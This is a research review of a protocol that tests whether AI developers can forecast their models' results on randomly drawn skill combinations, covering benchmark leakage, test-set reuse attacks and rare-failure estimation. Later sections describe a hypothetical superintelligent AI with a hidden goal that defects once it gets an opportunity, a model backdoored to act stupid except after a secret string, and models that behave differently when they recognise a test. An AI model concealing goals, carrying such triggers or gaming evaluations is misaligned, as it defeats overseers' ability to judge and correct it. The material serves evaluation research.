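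Researchers usually train models in sweeps, groups of runs that differ only in a few settings. A predictor trained on earlier runs scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep as the test run, and 0.28 when it didn't, so most of its apparent skill came from interpolating within the sweep. In the running example, a developer that has run a good part of the 9,880 cells may likewise forecast the remaining cells very well, but that would be little evidence of how well it would do with 40 different skills.

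Related runs also helped the language models. Adding the complete curves of three similar runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt reduced its error on loss curves by 39 percent, even though none came from the same sweep. A curve-fitting program given the same three runs did about as well (0.82 versus 0.80 for Sol).

Zhao, Li and colleagues also trained 72 models themselves, six for each combination of three learning rates, two schedules for the end of training, and the presence or absence of one code change. The change froze part of the network after step 150, which was after the portion of the curve that forecasters saw. Given a description, both leading models correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs that differed by this change. Picking whichever run was ahead when the forecast was made was right in 46 percent of pairs.

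This is an impressive forecast of what the change does, but it probably shouldn't count as 36 separate successes. Anyone who knew that freezing part of the network raises the final loss would have got nearly all the pairs right without knowing anything about learning rates or schedules. To test knowledge of combinations, one would have to ask whether freezing does more harm at some learning rates than at others, and compare the answers with a forecast that assumes the same harm everywhere.

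The study also offers some evidence for taking forecasts before showing results. When the strongest models saw two finished curves and two sets of settings from the same sweep, they matched them correctly 82 to 86 percent of the time. But when the researchers derived the matches from the models' forecasts, accuracy was close to chance. The models could recognise a setting's effect on a finished curve without being able to predict the curve. A developer may likewise be able to explain test results it could not have predicted, and its explanation could sound as convincing as if it had predicted them.

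### Forecasts from a rule

If someone knows the rule that governs a model's behaviour, a few measurements can replace thousands of runs. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested such a rule for skills that developers try to keep out of a model by withholding training data. They trained models on chess games, for example, but dropped some of the training signal for replies to check. For any test position, they compared models that had made equal progress on everything else and predicted

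odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where f is the share of the skill's training signal that remains, and the odds are the probability of a correct reply divided by the probability of a wrong one. Suppose a model with the full signal gives correct replies a probability of 90 percent, which is odds of 9, and a model with none gives them 50 percent, which is odds of 1. With a tenth of the signal, the predicted odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or 64 percent.

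For 15 small chess models, this rule's typical error was equivalent to about 1 percentage point near a success rate of 50 percent. The rule also worked fairly well for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had lost most of its training signal for countries' capitals. Its error there was equivalent to 3 or 4 points, compared with about 15 for a forecast that used only the share of signal kept.

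Outside these cases, the rule was off by the equivalent of 6 to 19 points for five skills in domains such as the board game Othello and written codes for molecules, and by about 35 points for a skill in an artificial bracket language. Fitting the rule to each domain reduced these errors to between 2 and 10 points. An additive baseline may also need refitting whenever the space changes.

Marosi and Antal also predicted larger models from smaller ones. They measured how withholding data delayed the chess skill in models with up to 431 million parameters, then applied the result to models with 1.28 and 3.0 billion. They needed the larger model's record from training on all the data, but nothing from the run they were predicting. For settings and sizes left out of the calibration, the median error was again about 1 point or less. Leaving a run out keeps its result from influencing the fitted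 numbers, but researchers can still see a bad prediction and choose a different rule unless they have committed to one in advance.

### Theories of which combinations succeed

The rule for withheld skills concerns single skills. Two other recent theories address combinations directly.

In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) studies very simple networks that learn facts about relations between items. The network gives each item a position and each relation a step between positions. Suppose relation z always links a to c when relation x links a to b and relation y links b to c. The step for z should then equal the sum of the steps for x and y. The network is trained on only some of the facts and tested on the z facts left out.

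According to the theory, one can tell from the list of training facts whether they determine the answer. The network can learn the combination if every arrangement that fits the facts makes z equal to x plus y. If other arrangements fit equally well, more training on the same facts won't determine the answer.

Rydel tested this with training sets in which no z fact joined the ends of any x-then-y path in the set. Networks with one, two and three layers got 10.9, 3.2 and 2.6 percent of the missing combinations right. After Rydel added a single fact joining the ends of one such path and trained for 2,000 further passes, they got 77.4, 100 and 100 percent right. Each network already got nearly all the relevant facts right before the addition, so a forecast based on its accuracy on x, y and z separately would have missed the difference.

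The theory also predicts when a combination becomes available. Rydel trained networks in 200 artificial worlds with 16 combinations each. At every depth, at least 98.8 percent of the predicted times were within 25 passes of the actual times. However, the calculation starts from the network's own initial weights and follows the average training step, which comes close to running the training itself. A compute cap on committed programs would probably rule it out of the protocol. By contrast, the check on whether the facts settle a combination needs only the training facts.

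In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study language models that reason in steps. They distinguish skills, such as substituting one expression into another, from routing, which determines where each intermediate result goes next. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model can handle a new combination if training has shown it every local connection the combination needs. For example, a model that has separately learned to pass results from step A to B, from B to C and from C to D should manage the whole chain without having seen it before.

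A forecaster that has the training records can use the theorem to assign a high probability of success to cells whose connections all occur in training. The theorem is less useful for the other cells, because it gives conditions for success but doesn't prove that a model fails without them.

Kong and colleagues found failures of this kind in their experiments with operations on strings of text. When they left one skill out of reinforcement learning, the model's performance on combinations recovered only if it practised combinations containing that skill, not if it practised the skill alone. This agrees with Pruthi and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls when an operation appears in unfamiliar positions. The fine-tuning experiment with the Skill-Mix skills seems to conflict with these findings, since its training included practice on single skills and performance on combinations still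 improved. However, its models may have seen those combinations in earlier training.

The evidence for the two theories does not rely on forecasts registered before the experiments. This matters less for Rydel, whose calculation has no settings to adjust to the results. Kong and colleagues' theorem leaves more room for hindsight, because someone has to decide what counts as one skill or one connection in a real model. A forecaster could remove that freedom by marking every cell in a published space as "all connections seen" or "some connection missing" and committing the list before the test combinations are drawn.

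### Which parts of the protocol these studies had

SCORE had the most complete design, but its forecasts were about research findings. The AI studies generally fixed their questions or methods in advance and scored every test case.

| Study | What it forecast | What it fixed in advance | Random draw after the forecasts | Simplest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | About 3,000 claims | Forecasts | About 5 percent of claims planned, rule for choosing them unclear | Half right by always saying "no" |
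| Park and colleagues | 79 results from new papers | Nothing, but the results were too new to look up | No | Average score |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Every condition in its test set | Test set, methods and main claims | No | Average of other models |
| *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* | Every item in its test sets | Separate test data | No | Random forecasts |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | 682 training runs | Hashes of the three main test sets | No | Last value seen |
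| Marosi and Antal | Runs left out of the calibration | Calibration on other runs | No | Share of training signal kept |
| Rydel | 16 combinations in each of 200 worlds | Initial weights | No | Networks without the linking fact |

The lack of a draw matters less here than it would with a regulator, because these researchers had little to gain from making one forecaster look better than another and they controlled what each forecaster saw.

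None of the AI studies compared its forecasts with an additive baseline built from single ingredients, and this is the more important gap for learning about combinations. *Strangers to Themselves* has the data for that comparison. Its discrimination test is a grid whose cells pair a type of decision with a demographic group, and the researchers have published both their measurements and the predictions. Anyone could fit an additive forecast to part of that grid, draw test cells at random from the rest and see whether any of the study's 15 methods does better, without running a model again. The best of those methods reached a correlation of only 0.31 on this test, so the additive forecast might well be more accurate.

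## How the protocol relates to benchmarks that generate fresh items

Park and colleagues tested GPT-5's forecasts on results so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. Benchmark makers also use new items, but they do it to keep test questions out of a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset D together with a rule T that changes it before each test, so the version used at time t is Tₜ(D). If D is empty, the rule creates every item from scratch. A static benchmark uses the same D every time.

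Static benchmarks can fail badly once their items leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study of four public models, found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base would answer a test question and then write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counted such leaks for 96 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80 percent of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. (This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway.)

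Fresh items can reveal when a model's high score depends on having trained on the test questions. *CoEval* (2026) demonstrated this in a controlled experiment by training a very small model on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. GPT-4o mini scored 84.5 percent on the same questions. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74 percent and GPT-4o mini scored 81 percent. With so few questions, the seven-point difference between the models could be chance, but the small model's 26-point drop could not.

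### Where the new items come from

People can write items designed to be hard for current models. In *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), annotators tried to write examples that a target model would get wrong but another person would get right. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, annotators must run each question on four leading models and check that at least one gets it wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models instead write the questions for one another, and people settle disputes. Of 2,464 pairings, 1,897 produced a valid question, and people had to settle only 61 claims.

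Items written this way give a biased picture of how often models fail. Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that Humanity's Last Exam consists only of questions that five chosen models failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any other model. This selection would also make a forecasting test of the five uninformative, because anyone who knew the rule could correctly forecast failure on every question. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, also prove that when researchers alternate between collecting such examples and training on them, model improvement can stall after three rounds.

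A program can also generate items from templates or graphs. GSM-Symbolic fills the blanks in mathematics questions with random values. DyVal builds a random graph of calculations, turns it into text and asks for the value at the root. Adding nodes and links makes the question harder. In the more recent *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a model reads invented documents, works out what puzzle they contain, solves it and takes the action that the documents' rules require. Eisner describes a generator that proves each puzzle has exactly one solution and that removing any clue would allow another. Eisner ran 25 models on 600 puzzles. When the documents came without a question, success rates ranged from 4 to 80 percent, with GPT-6 Astra highest. The lowest scores are less reliable because providers' content filters blocked some models on many puzzles (Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600).

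Anyone can produce new puzzles from new seeds, so there is no fixed test set for a developer to train on. A developer can still train on the generator's output, and Eisner acknowledges that a model might then learn the style of the puzzles.

The third source is material that appeared after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each. *Position* (2026) describes LiveBench, which replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so the full set changes roughly every six months. Such benchmarks need constant updating. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which use real software problems, still add tasks, but the last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro covers July to September 2025.

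Release dates alone don't settle whether a model has seen a benchmark's items in training. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) reports that performance on LiveCodeBench drops by 15 to 20 percent on problems released after a model's training cutoff, and treats this as evidence of leakage. But later contests are also harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates leakage from difficulty by looking at models whose training data ends after the last problem. Those models could have seen every problem, so any drop in their scores on later problems reflects difficulty alone. Scores can also be higher on newer items. *EvoOtter* (2026) tests a program that writes tests to reproduce software bugs, and one version succeeded on 48.1 percent of 162 older items and 54.6 percent of 227 newer ones. That difference could be chance, but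 it gives no sign of leakage. New material may also contain old items, since programmers copy code between projects and contests reuse problems.

### Seen by the model or run by the forecaster

A dynamic benchmark uses fresh items so that they won't have been in the model's training data. The protocol ensures that forecasters haven't run the items before committing their forecasts. A test can meet one condition without the other. Suppose an outside team forecasts ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's results on HumanEval and commits its table before running any of the problems. These are real forecasts, but nearly all the problems were in the model's training data. The model scores 100 percent on them, so a team that knew about the leak could enter 99 percent in every cell of the table and get an almost perfect Brier score.

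Suppose the administrator writes new programming problems and gives the team a copy of the model and a day to forecast its results. The problems can't have been in the model's training data, but the team can run the model on all of them before the deadline and submit the observed results as its forecasts.

An administrator needs both conditions to learn whether a developer understands how its model generalises. Without the first, the developer could do well by searching its training data for the test combinations.

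Cheng and colleagues propose PeerBench, a benchmark whose items stay secret until the model runs on them. The protocol instead publishes every cell and hides only which cells will be scored.

Contest problems could satisfy both conditions if forecasters committed before the next contest, since nobody can test a model on a problem that doesn't exist yet. But forecasters would have to make predictions about types of problem, such as "a hard problem about graphs", which has the same drawback as giving a developer only a high-level description of the test.

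### One run for both scores

A single run of the protocol can measure both the model and the forecasters. After the forecasters commit their tables, a public seed determines which 200 cells are tested and how the generator fills in the details of each prompt, such as the topic of the text. If the model passes 120 of the 200 prompts, its benchmark score is 60 percent, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The same 200 outcomes give each forecaster an average Brier score without further model runs. The administrator can test several models on the same draw, with a separate forecast table for each model.

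Generated items suit the protocol best, because the administrator can list the combinations before any item exists. Items that people write to make the model fail don't suit it, because the model's failures determine which items enter the test.

An existing generator may offer too few cells. Eisner's puzzles are practically unlimited in number, but they fall into only 90 cells, defined by six levels of difficulty, three ways of presenting the task and five settings, such as a hotel or a theatre. A forecaster could run several puzzles from every cell before the draw and know each pass rate fairly well. To prevent this, the administrator would need to vary the ingredients of the puzzles, such as which types of clue occur together.

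### How long a space lasts

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) gives a strict example of how to treat used test data. Modgil trained small networks on simulated fluid flow and tested, in three studies, whether the networks' internal states reflected physical quantities such as energy. A frozen script opened each test set exactly once. In the second and third studies, the software opened a set only if the registered plan was committed and unmodified.

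Modgil then retired the test sets. In the third study, it was unclear whether one network would have passed without a particular correction. Modgil used exploration data to examine this instead of rerunning the network on the test data. Later test sets came from the same simulator with different seeds.

New seeds help a forecasting test less than they help a benchmark. A new prompt that combines metaphor, red herring and modus ponens is a new item for the model, but a forecaster who has seen the result for that cell already has a good idea of how the model will do. Once the administrator publishes the results of a draw, the drawn cells become executed cells for every forecaster, so if the next round allows new forecasts for the same model, it needs other cells.

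Each round draws 200 of the 9,880 three-skill cells, or about 2 percent, so after five rounds about a tenth of the space is public. Chen and colleagues measure how quickly a dynamic benchmark repeats itself by its collision rate, the share of items that two independent versions have in common. If the administrator drew from the whole space every time, this rate would be 2 percent, or about 4 cells in 200. They also count how many new versions it takes to reproduce every item of an earlier one, which here would be about 290 rounds.

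Interpolation uses up the space much sooner, because a public result also helps to predict cells that nobody has drawn. The last column of the table gives the expected Brier score of an additive baseline fitted only to public results, assuming it would score 0.20 if its parameters were exactly right.

| Rounds | Public cells | Public results per skill | Public neighbours of each undrawn cell | Additive baseline |
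|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 400 | 30 | 4 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 75 | 11 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 150 | 22 | 0.204 |

After one round, there are too few public results to improve on forecasting 50 percent for every cell. After five, anyone can use them to come close to the best additive forecast without running the model. If an undrawn cell's public neighbours, which share two of its three skills, pass about half the time, the standard error of their average is 33 percentage points after one round and 15 after five. The administrator should therefore refit its baselines to all the public results before each round, so that forecasters can't get credit for what earlier rounds revealed.

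How much this matters depends on the price of a run. Five rounds give forecasters results that would cost them $10 at one cent a cell, or $300,000 at $300 a cell. At the higher price, a forecaster that could not have afforded the results gets them for free.

Adding ten skills to the list of 40 creates 9,720 new cells, nearly as many as the original space contains. Of these, 7,800 combine one new skill with two old ones, so forecasters already know something about the old pair. Another 1,800 contain two new skills, and only 120 contain only new skills. The administrator could draw the same number of cells from each group and report the scores separately, to see how much a forecaster relies on the old results.

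Taking the 40 skills four at a time gives 91,390 cells. After five rounds of three-skill combinations, about 35 percent of them would contain at least one public set of three. A model may also handle four skills much worse than three, as GPT-4 did in Skill-Mix, so the administrator would need a new trial to check that results still vary between cells.

*WeightBench* (2026) is designed to grow in this way. In one of its tasks, an AI agent has to find and remove inactive units in a small network. The agent must trace the network's logic through three layers at the first level of difficulty and nine at the second, up to a current limit of 24. The benchmark also rebuilds the networks from new seeds and rearranges their units, so an agent can't memorise where to look. In a forecasting test, increasing the depth by combining more skills changes the question as well as supplying new cells, because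 a forecaster may understand how the model combines three skills and still misjudge how quickly its performance falls as more are added.

Forecasters who can submit many tables can work out which cells were drawn, even if the administrator publishes only the scores, so the draw can't be safely reused. Suppose a forecaster changes the forecast for one cell from 50 to 60 percent and resubmits the table. If the cell is in the draw, the average score over 200 cells improves by 0.00045 when the model passed and worsens by 0.00055 when it failed. If the score stays the same, the cell isn't in the draw.

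Rounding the scores or announcing only new records would reveal less, but even records can reveal a lot when there are many. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study how large a hidden test set must be to track the best result accurately over k submissions, each of which may depend on earlier feedback. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with the logarithm of k. Once the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size grows with the square root of k, which is much faster.

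Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two models at random, then using the feedback to build a final program. When the feedback showed only new records for the overall average, the final program came first on the reused test but not on fresh data in 49 percent of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the feedback showed the task scores of every program that no earlier one had dominated across the tasks, this happened in 95 percent of trials. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. An administrator who accepts one table per model version faces much less risk, but should be wary of publishing separate scores for all 40 skills before reusing the same draw.

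When a new model version is released, combinations with published results become partly usable again for testing forecasters, because those results describe an earlier model and are only a proxy for the new model's results. The same combinations become less suitable for benchmark scores, because the new model may have trained on the published prompts and answers. PeerBench would handle this by retiring a fixed share of its items after every round and never using an item for new scores once it is public. An administrator who wants both forecast and benchmark scores from one run should follow the same rule, even when the next model is new to every forecaster.

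## What a good score shows about understanding

A regulator who sees a good score might reason as follows:

1. The developer accurately predicted how the model would do on new combinations of ingredients.
2. It could not have run enough of those combinations to know the answers.
3. Simpler methods, such as an additive baseline, would have predicted them less well.
4. The developer therefore understands how the model combines these ingredients.
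5. It can therefore predict the behaviour that matters once the model is in use.

The administrator can check, at least roughly, the accuracy, how difficult cheating would be, and the baselines. Understanding and success in deployment have to be inferred, and nobody seems to have tested either inference on a real developer.

The claim about accuracy is the best supported, because a random draw of 200 cells gives the average score over all 9,880 to within a few hundredths. The claims about cheating and simpler methods matter because they limit how often a developer can pass without understanding anything. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer understands its model, and expects developers with that understanding to pass 80 percent of the time. If developers without it pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the regulator's estimate to 77 percent. If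 they pass 60 percent of the time, because the combinations take so little compute that they can run most of them, a pass raises it only to 36 percent.

Even when a space takes a lot of compute to cover, a good score leaves some doubt about understanding, because no administrator can try every simple method. Weak stand-ins can be surprisingly good. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), for example, reports that small models' predictions on some tests correlated highly with a large model's, even though the small models did no better than guessing.

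### Prediction without understanding

Evan Hubinger doubts that predicting testable behaviour requires the relevant kind of understanding. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he points out that someone who wanted to predict language models in general would probably do best to study web text and practise guessing the next word. That person would learn very little about what happens inside the network.

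A developer relying on general knowledge would do no better than outside experts or a forecast based on other models, so beating both suggests that the developer knows something specific to this model. But the developer may still have learned only where the model fails, not why.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the history of astronomy to argue that understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could list where Mars had been and predict its position by interpolation, which took only a little understanding. Kepler understood more, because he derived the positions from an elliptical model and three laws of motion. A developer that predicts well only because it has run many neighbouring cells has the kind of understanding Brahe had. If its forecasts are clearly more accurate than interpolation from the same cells, it may have found an underlying model, as Kepler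 did.

A model can predict new cases almost perfectly without a correct account of their cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance.

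Their experiments with the board game Othello are closer to pass/fail forecasting. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. A developer whose forecasts only have to separate passes from failures could likewise learn just enough to tell them apart.

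Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with gravity to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the network, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it computed forces instead. Either method can predict an ordinary orbit, so accuracy on ordinary orbits doesn't show which one a network uses. The difference would matter if a passing star disturbed the planet, because the old ellipse would no longer apply.

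*Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), a paper on models in biology, argues that predictive success alone leaves the question of causal mechanisms "untouched". That seems too strong for a test with committed forecasts and good baselines, because a developer with a badly wrong idea of how skills interfere would mispredict many cells. But two accounts of a model can agree on all 9,880 cells and disagree elsewhere, and no draw from the space could distinguish them.

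Hubinger calls measuring understanding an open problem and has suggested other signs that a developer understands its model. The developer might show that it can remove a particular failure solely by deleting training data, though he concedes that retraining a large model would cost too much. Or it might explain exactly why each past failure occurred. Explaining a failure afterwards is probably easier than predicting it, as explanation was for the language models in the experiment with training curves.

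### Turner's next-token test

Alex Turner proposed a much more demanding test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (June 2023). Without running the model, the developer must predict the probability of each possible next word for hundreds of prompts supplied by the government. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", for example, the developer might predict 4 percent for "unlocked" and 1.5 percent for "achieved". The developer may use other AI systems only if it can predict their outputs equally well. To pass, its average error in the log probabilities must stay within a fixed tolerance.

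Turner thought that knowledge of web text would help a developer predict the probabilities, but not finely enough. He expected that the developer would have to model the relevant circuits in the network, at least implicitly. Developers would also have a reason to build more predictable models and to fund research on understanding them.

He shared the worry that the test might be too strict, since passing it for even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort. But he thought predicting only which algorithm a model would write in a coding task was far too easy, and pass/fail forecasts are even less detailed. A good score in the protocol is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a pass in Turner's test would be, though developers have a realistic chance of earning it.

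In the comments, Hubinger replied that Turner was guessing, and a guess was not enough to label a model safe. He described a superintelligent AI that has a hidden goal and predicts web text only as a means to it. A developer could forecast the AI's outputs by building the best possible predictor of web text, without learning anything about the goal. The forecasts would hold until the AI had a good opportunity to act against the developer, and would then be useless.

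On 26 June 2023 Turner conceded the main point and withdrew his claim that passing the test was sufficient for deploying a powerful model. He now thought such models should probably face an indefinite ban, and that the test was one more tool for evaluating models. He also accepted that 200 correct predictions might be compatible with several different algorithms. But he still suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internals, and he regarded Hubinger's AI as a hypothetical worst case. He thought developers who had to predict each generation of models before training a larger one would not start with a superintelligence.

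On 26 March 2024 Turner added that he no longer endorsed the post, because he had realised he didn't believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. His reason was about deceptive alignment rather than the test, so the retraction isn't evidence that someone can forecast accurately without understanding.

One of his suggestions in the exchange was to ask developers to predict what a model does after someone edits its internal activity, for example by switching off some of its attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another). Knowledge of web text wouldn't be enough to make these predictions. The suggestion would fit the protocol well, because an administrator could treat the edits as ingredients. With the unedited model and four edits, the running example grows to 49,400 cells.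 A developer who knew why the model fails might be able to predict how an edit changes the failures, but knowing only where it fails would give little basis for doing so.

Another commenter noticed that a developer could pass the test by correctly predicting that its model will do harm. Turner agreed that the test covers only whether a model is predictable. The protocol has the same limit, so a regulator has to look at the forecasts and outcomes themselves to judge whether the model is safe.

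### From the published space to real use

Even if the developer understands how the model combines the 40 skills, users will still ask for things outside the space. Hubinger sees no clear reason why skill at predicting testable behaviour should carry over to the cases that matter most, some of which are impossible to stage. His example in *When can we trust model evaluations?* is a model that looks for the factors of RSA-2048 in its input. The model could easily check the factors, but no tester can supply them because the number is so large that nobody has factored it. A model may also behave differently whenever it recognises a test.

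Explanations can break down in much more ordinary cases. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified parts of each model, a common way to work out what a network computes, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

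In one version of the model, the vectors that control attention were compressed to four dimensions. This version made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, but often differed on new patterns. Another version could attend to only one earlier position at a time. It matched the original on both training and new patterns, but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

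A draw of new combinations would expose the compressed version, but it would expose the other one only if the space included deeper nesting, which an administrator who wants to test combinations alone should leave out. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models trained on Java code on other programming languages.

A developer might make accurate forecasts using such a simplified copy of its model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, warns against reading too much into these copies. Researchers who find no circuits for deception in the copy can't conclude that the original has none. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) offers the sensible rule that, without a plausible mechanism, one should usually trust predictions only as far as one can check them against outcomes. By that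 rule, a good score supports the developer's forecasts for the 9,880 cells. To trust its forecasts for other uses, a regulator needs a reason to think that the same mechanisms apply there.

### Ingredients that nobody listed

The administrator chooses the ingredients, so even testing every combination gives no information about an ingredient missing from the list. Suppose the model handles all 40 skills safely in English but gives dangerous advice in Welsh. If every prompt is in English, a developer could score perfectly without knowing about the problem. Omitting a single skill also leaves out the 780 three-skill combinations it would have formed with the 40 on the list.

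A dishonest developer could create such a gap on purpose. A commenter on Turner's post suggested training a model to be very stupid, and so easy to predict, unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Turner took the objection seriously.

Administrators can reduce honest omissions by asking users, red-teamers and rival developers to nominate ingredients. They can also draw the 40 skills at random from a much longer public catalogue. The score is then evidence about the whole catalogue, although less precise than it is about the 40 skills. But no catalogue will contain a secret string, so finding one would require another method, such as searching the training data.

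### Failures too rare to draw

Suppose the model does something dangerous in 10 of the 9,880 cells, and the developer expects nothing of the kind in any of them. The chance that a draw of 200 includes at least one of the ten is about

1 − (1 − 200/9,880)¹⁰ ≈ 0.185

To have a 95 percent chance of catching one, the administrator would have to draw about 2,560 cells, a quarter of the space.

The average score barely changes even when the draw includes such a failure. If the developer forecast a 1 percent chance of a dangerous response and one occurs, that cell's Brier score is 0.98, which adds 0.005 to the average over 200 cells, or about a third of the standard error. If the administrator ran the whole space, the ten failures together would add only 0.001 to the average. Yet if users requested all combinations equally often, a million requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous responses.

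Hubinger makes the same complaint more generally in a follow-up comment on his post, where he asks for tests of understanding that give worst-case guarantees and aren't tied to a narrow distribution. He argues that a developer that passes a test based on an average is in much the same position as one that has only run ordinary behavioural tests, because it isn't clear that its understanding would help with the worst failures. The administrator can at least publish every large miss next to the average, and draw more heavily from cells where a failure would do the most harm.

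Failures can also be rare within a cell. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs of every cell, a draw of 200 has only a 2 percent chance of showing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for such failures. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, using either many runs or the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts, assuming that −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

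For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability p of one in a million of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so using ten times as many prompts multiplies the logarithm by about two-thirds. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the logarithm falls to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 runs.

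In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of cases. Across all sample sizes tested, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The researchers did not study what happens when users' requests differ from the test prompts, and they note that attackers may adapt.

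*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports reliable forecasts of worst-case risk for 70 percent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests, based on the other 30 percent. But the set consists of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and since the split was random, most of the 309 probably had paraphrases in both parts.

An administrator could apply the method of Jones and colleagues to the drawn cells. With 100 runs for each of 200 cells, this would cost $200 at one cent a run and $6 million at $300 a run. It would estimate how bad the worst cell is but would not identify that cell. It would also fail if the model always misbehaved in ten cells and never in the rest, because results from the other cells would contain no evidence of the ten.

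### More tests instead of predictions

Chan wondered whether developers would do better to run more evaluations than to predict their results. They would when runs are cheap, since a developer that can run all 9,880 cells for $99 doesn't need to forecast them. Even when runs are expensive, a regulator can estimate the overall failure rate without forecasts. If the model passes all 200 drawn cells, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the model fails in fewer than about 1.5 percent of the space.

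Forecasts are useful for the cells that nobody runs. Suppose the model fails dangerously in 988 cells, 10 percent of the total, and running more than a few hundred cells is too expensive. A developer that knows only the overall rate could block 988 cells at random, but 10 percent of the remaining cells would still be dangerous. If 80 percent of the failures are in the 988 cells that another developer forecast as riskiest, blocking those cells would lower the rate in the rest to 2.2 percent. The administrator can check this from the draw, which should contain about 20 failures, with about 16 in those 988 cells. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the developer knows why the model fails.

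More testing also can't remove the need to predict. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. The best reply to Chan's doubt is that any decision to release a model still depends on assumptions about untested cases, and a prediction test checks such assumptions.
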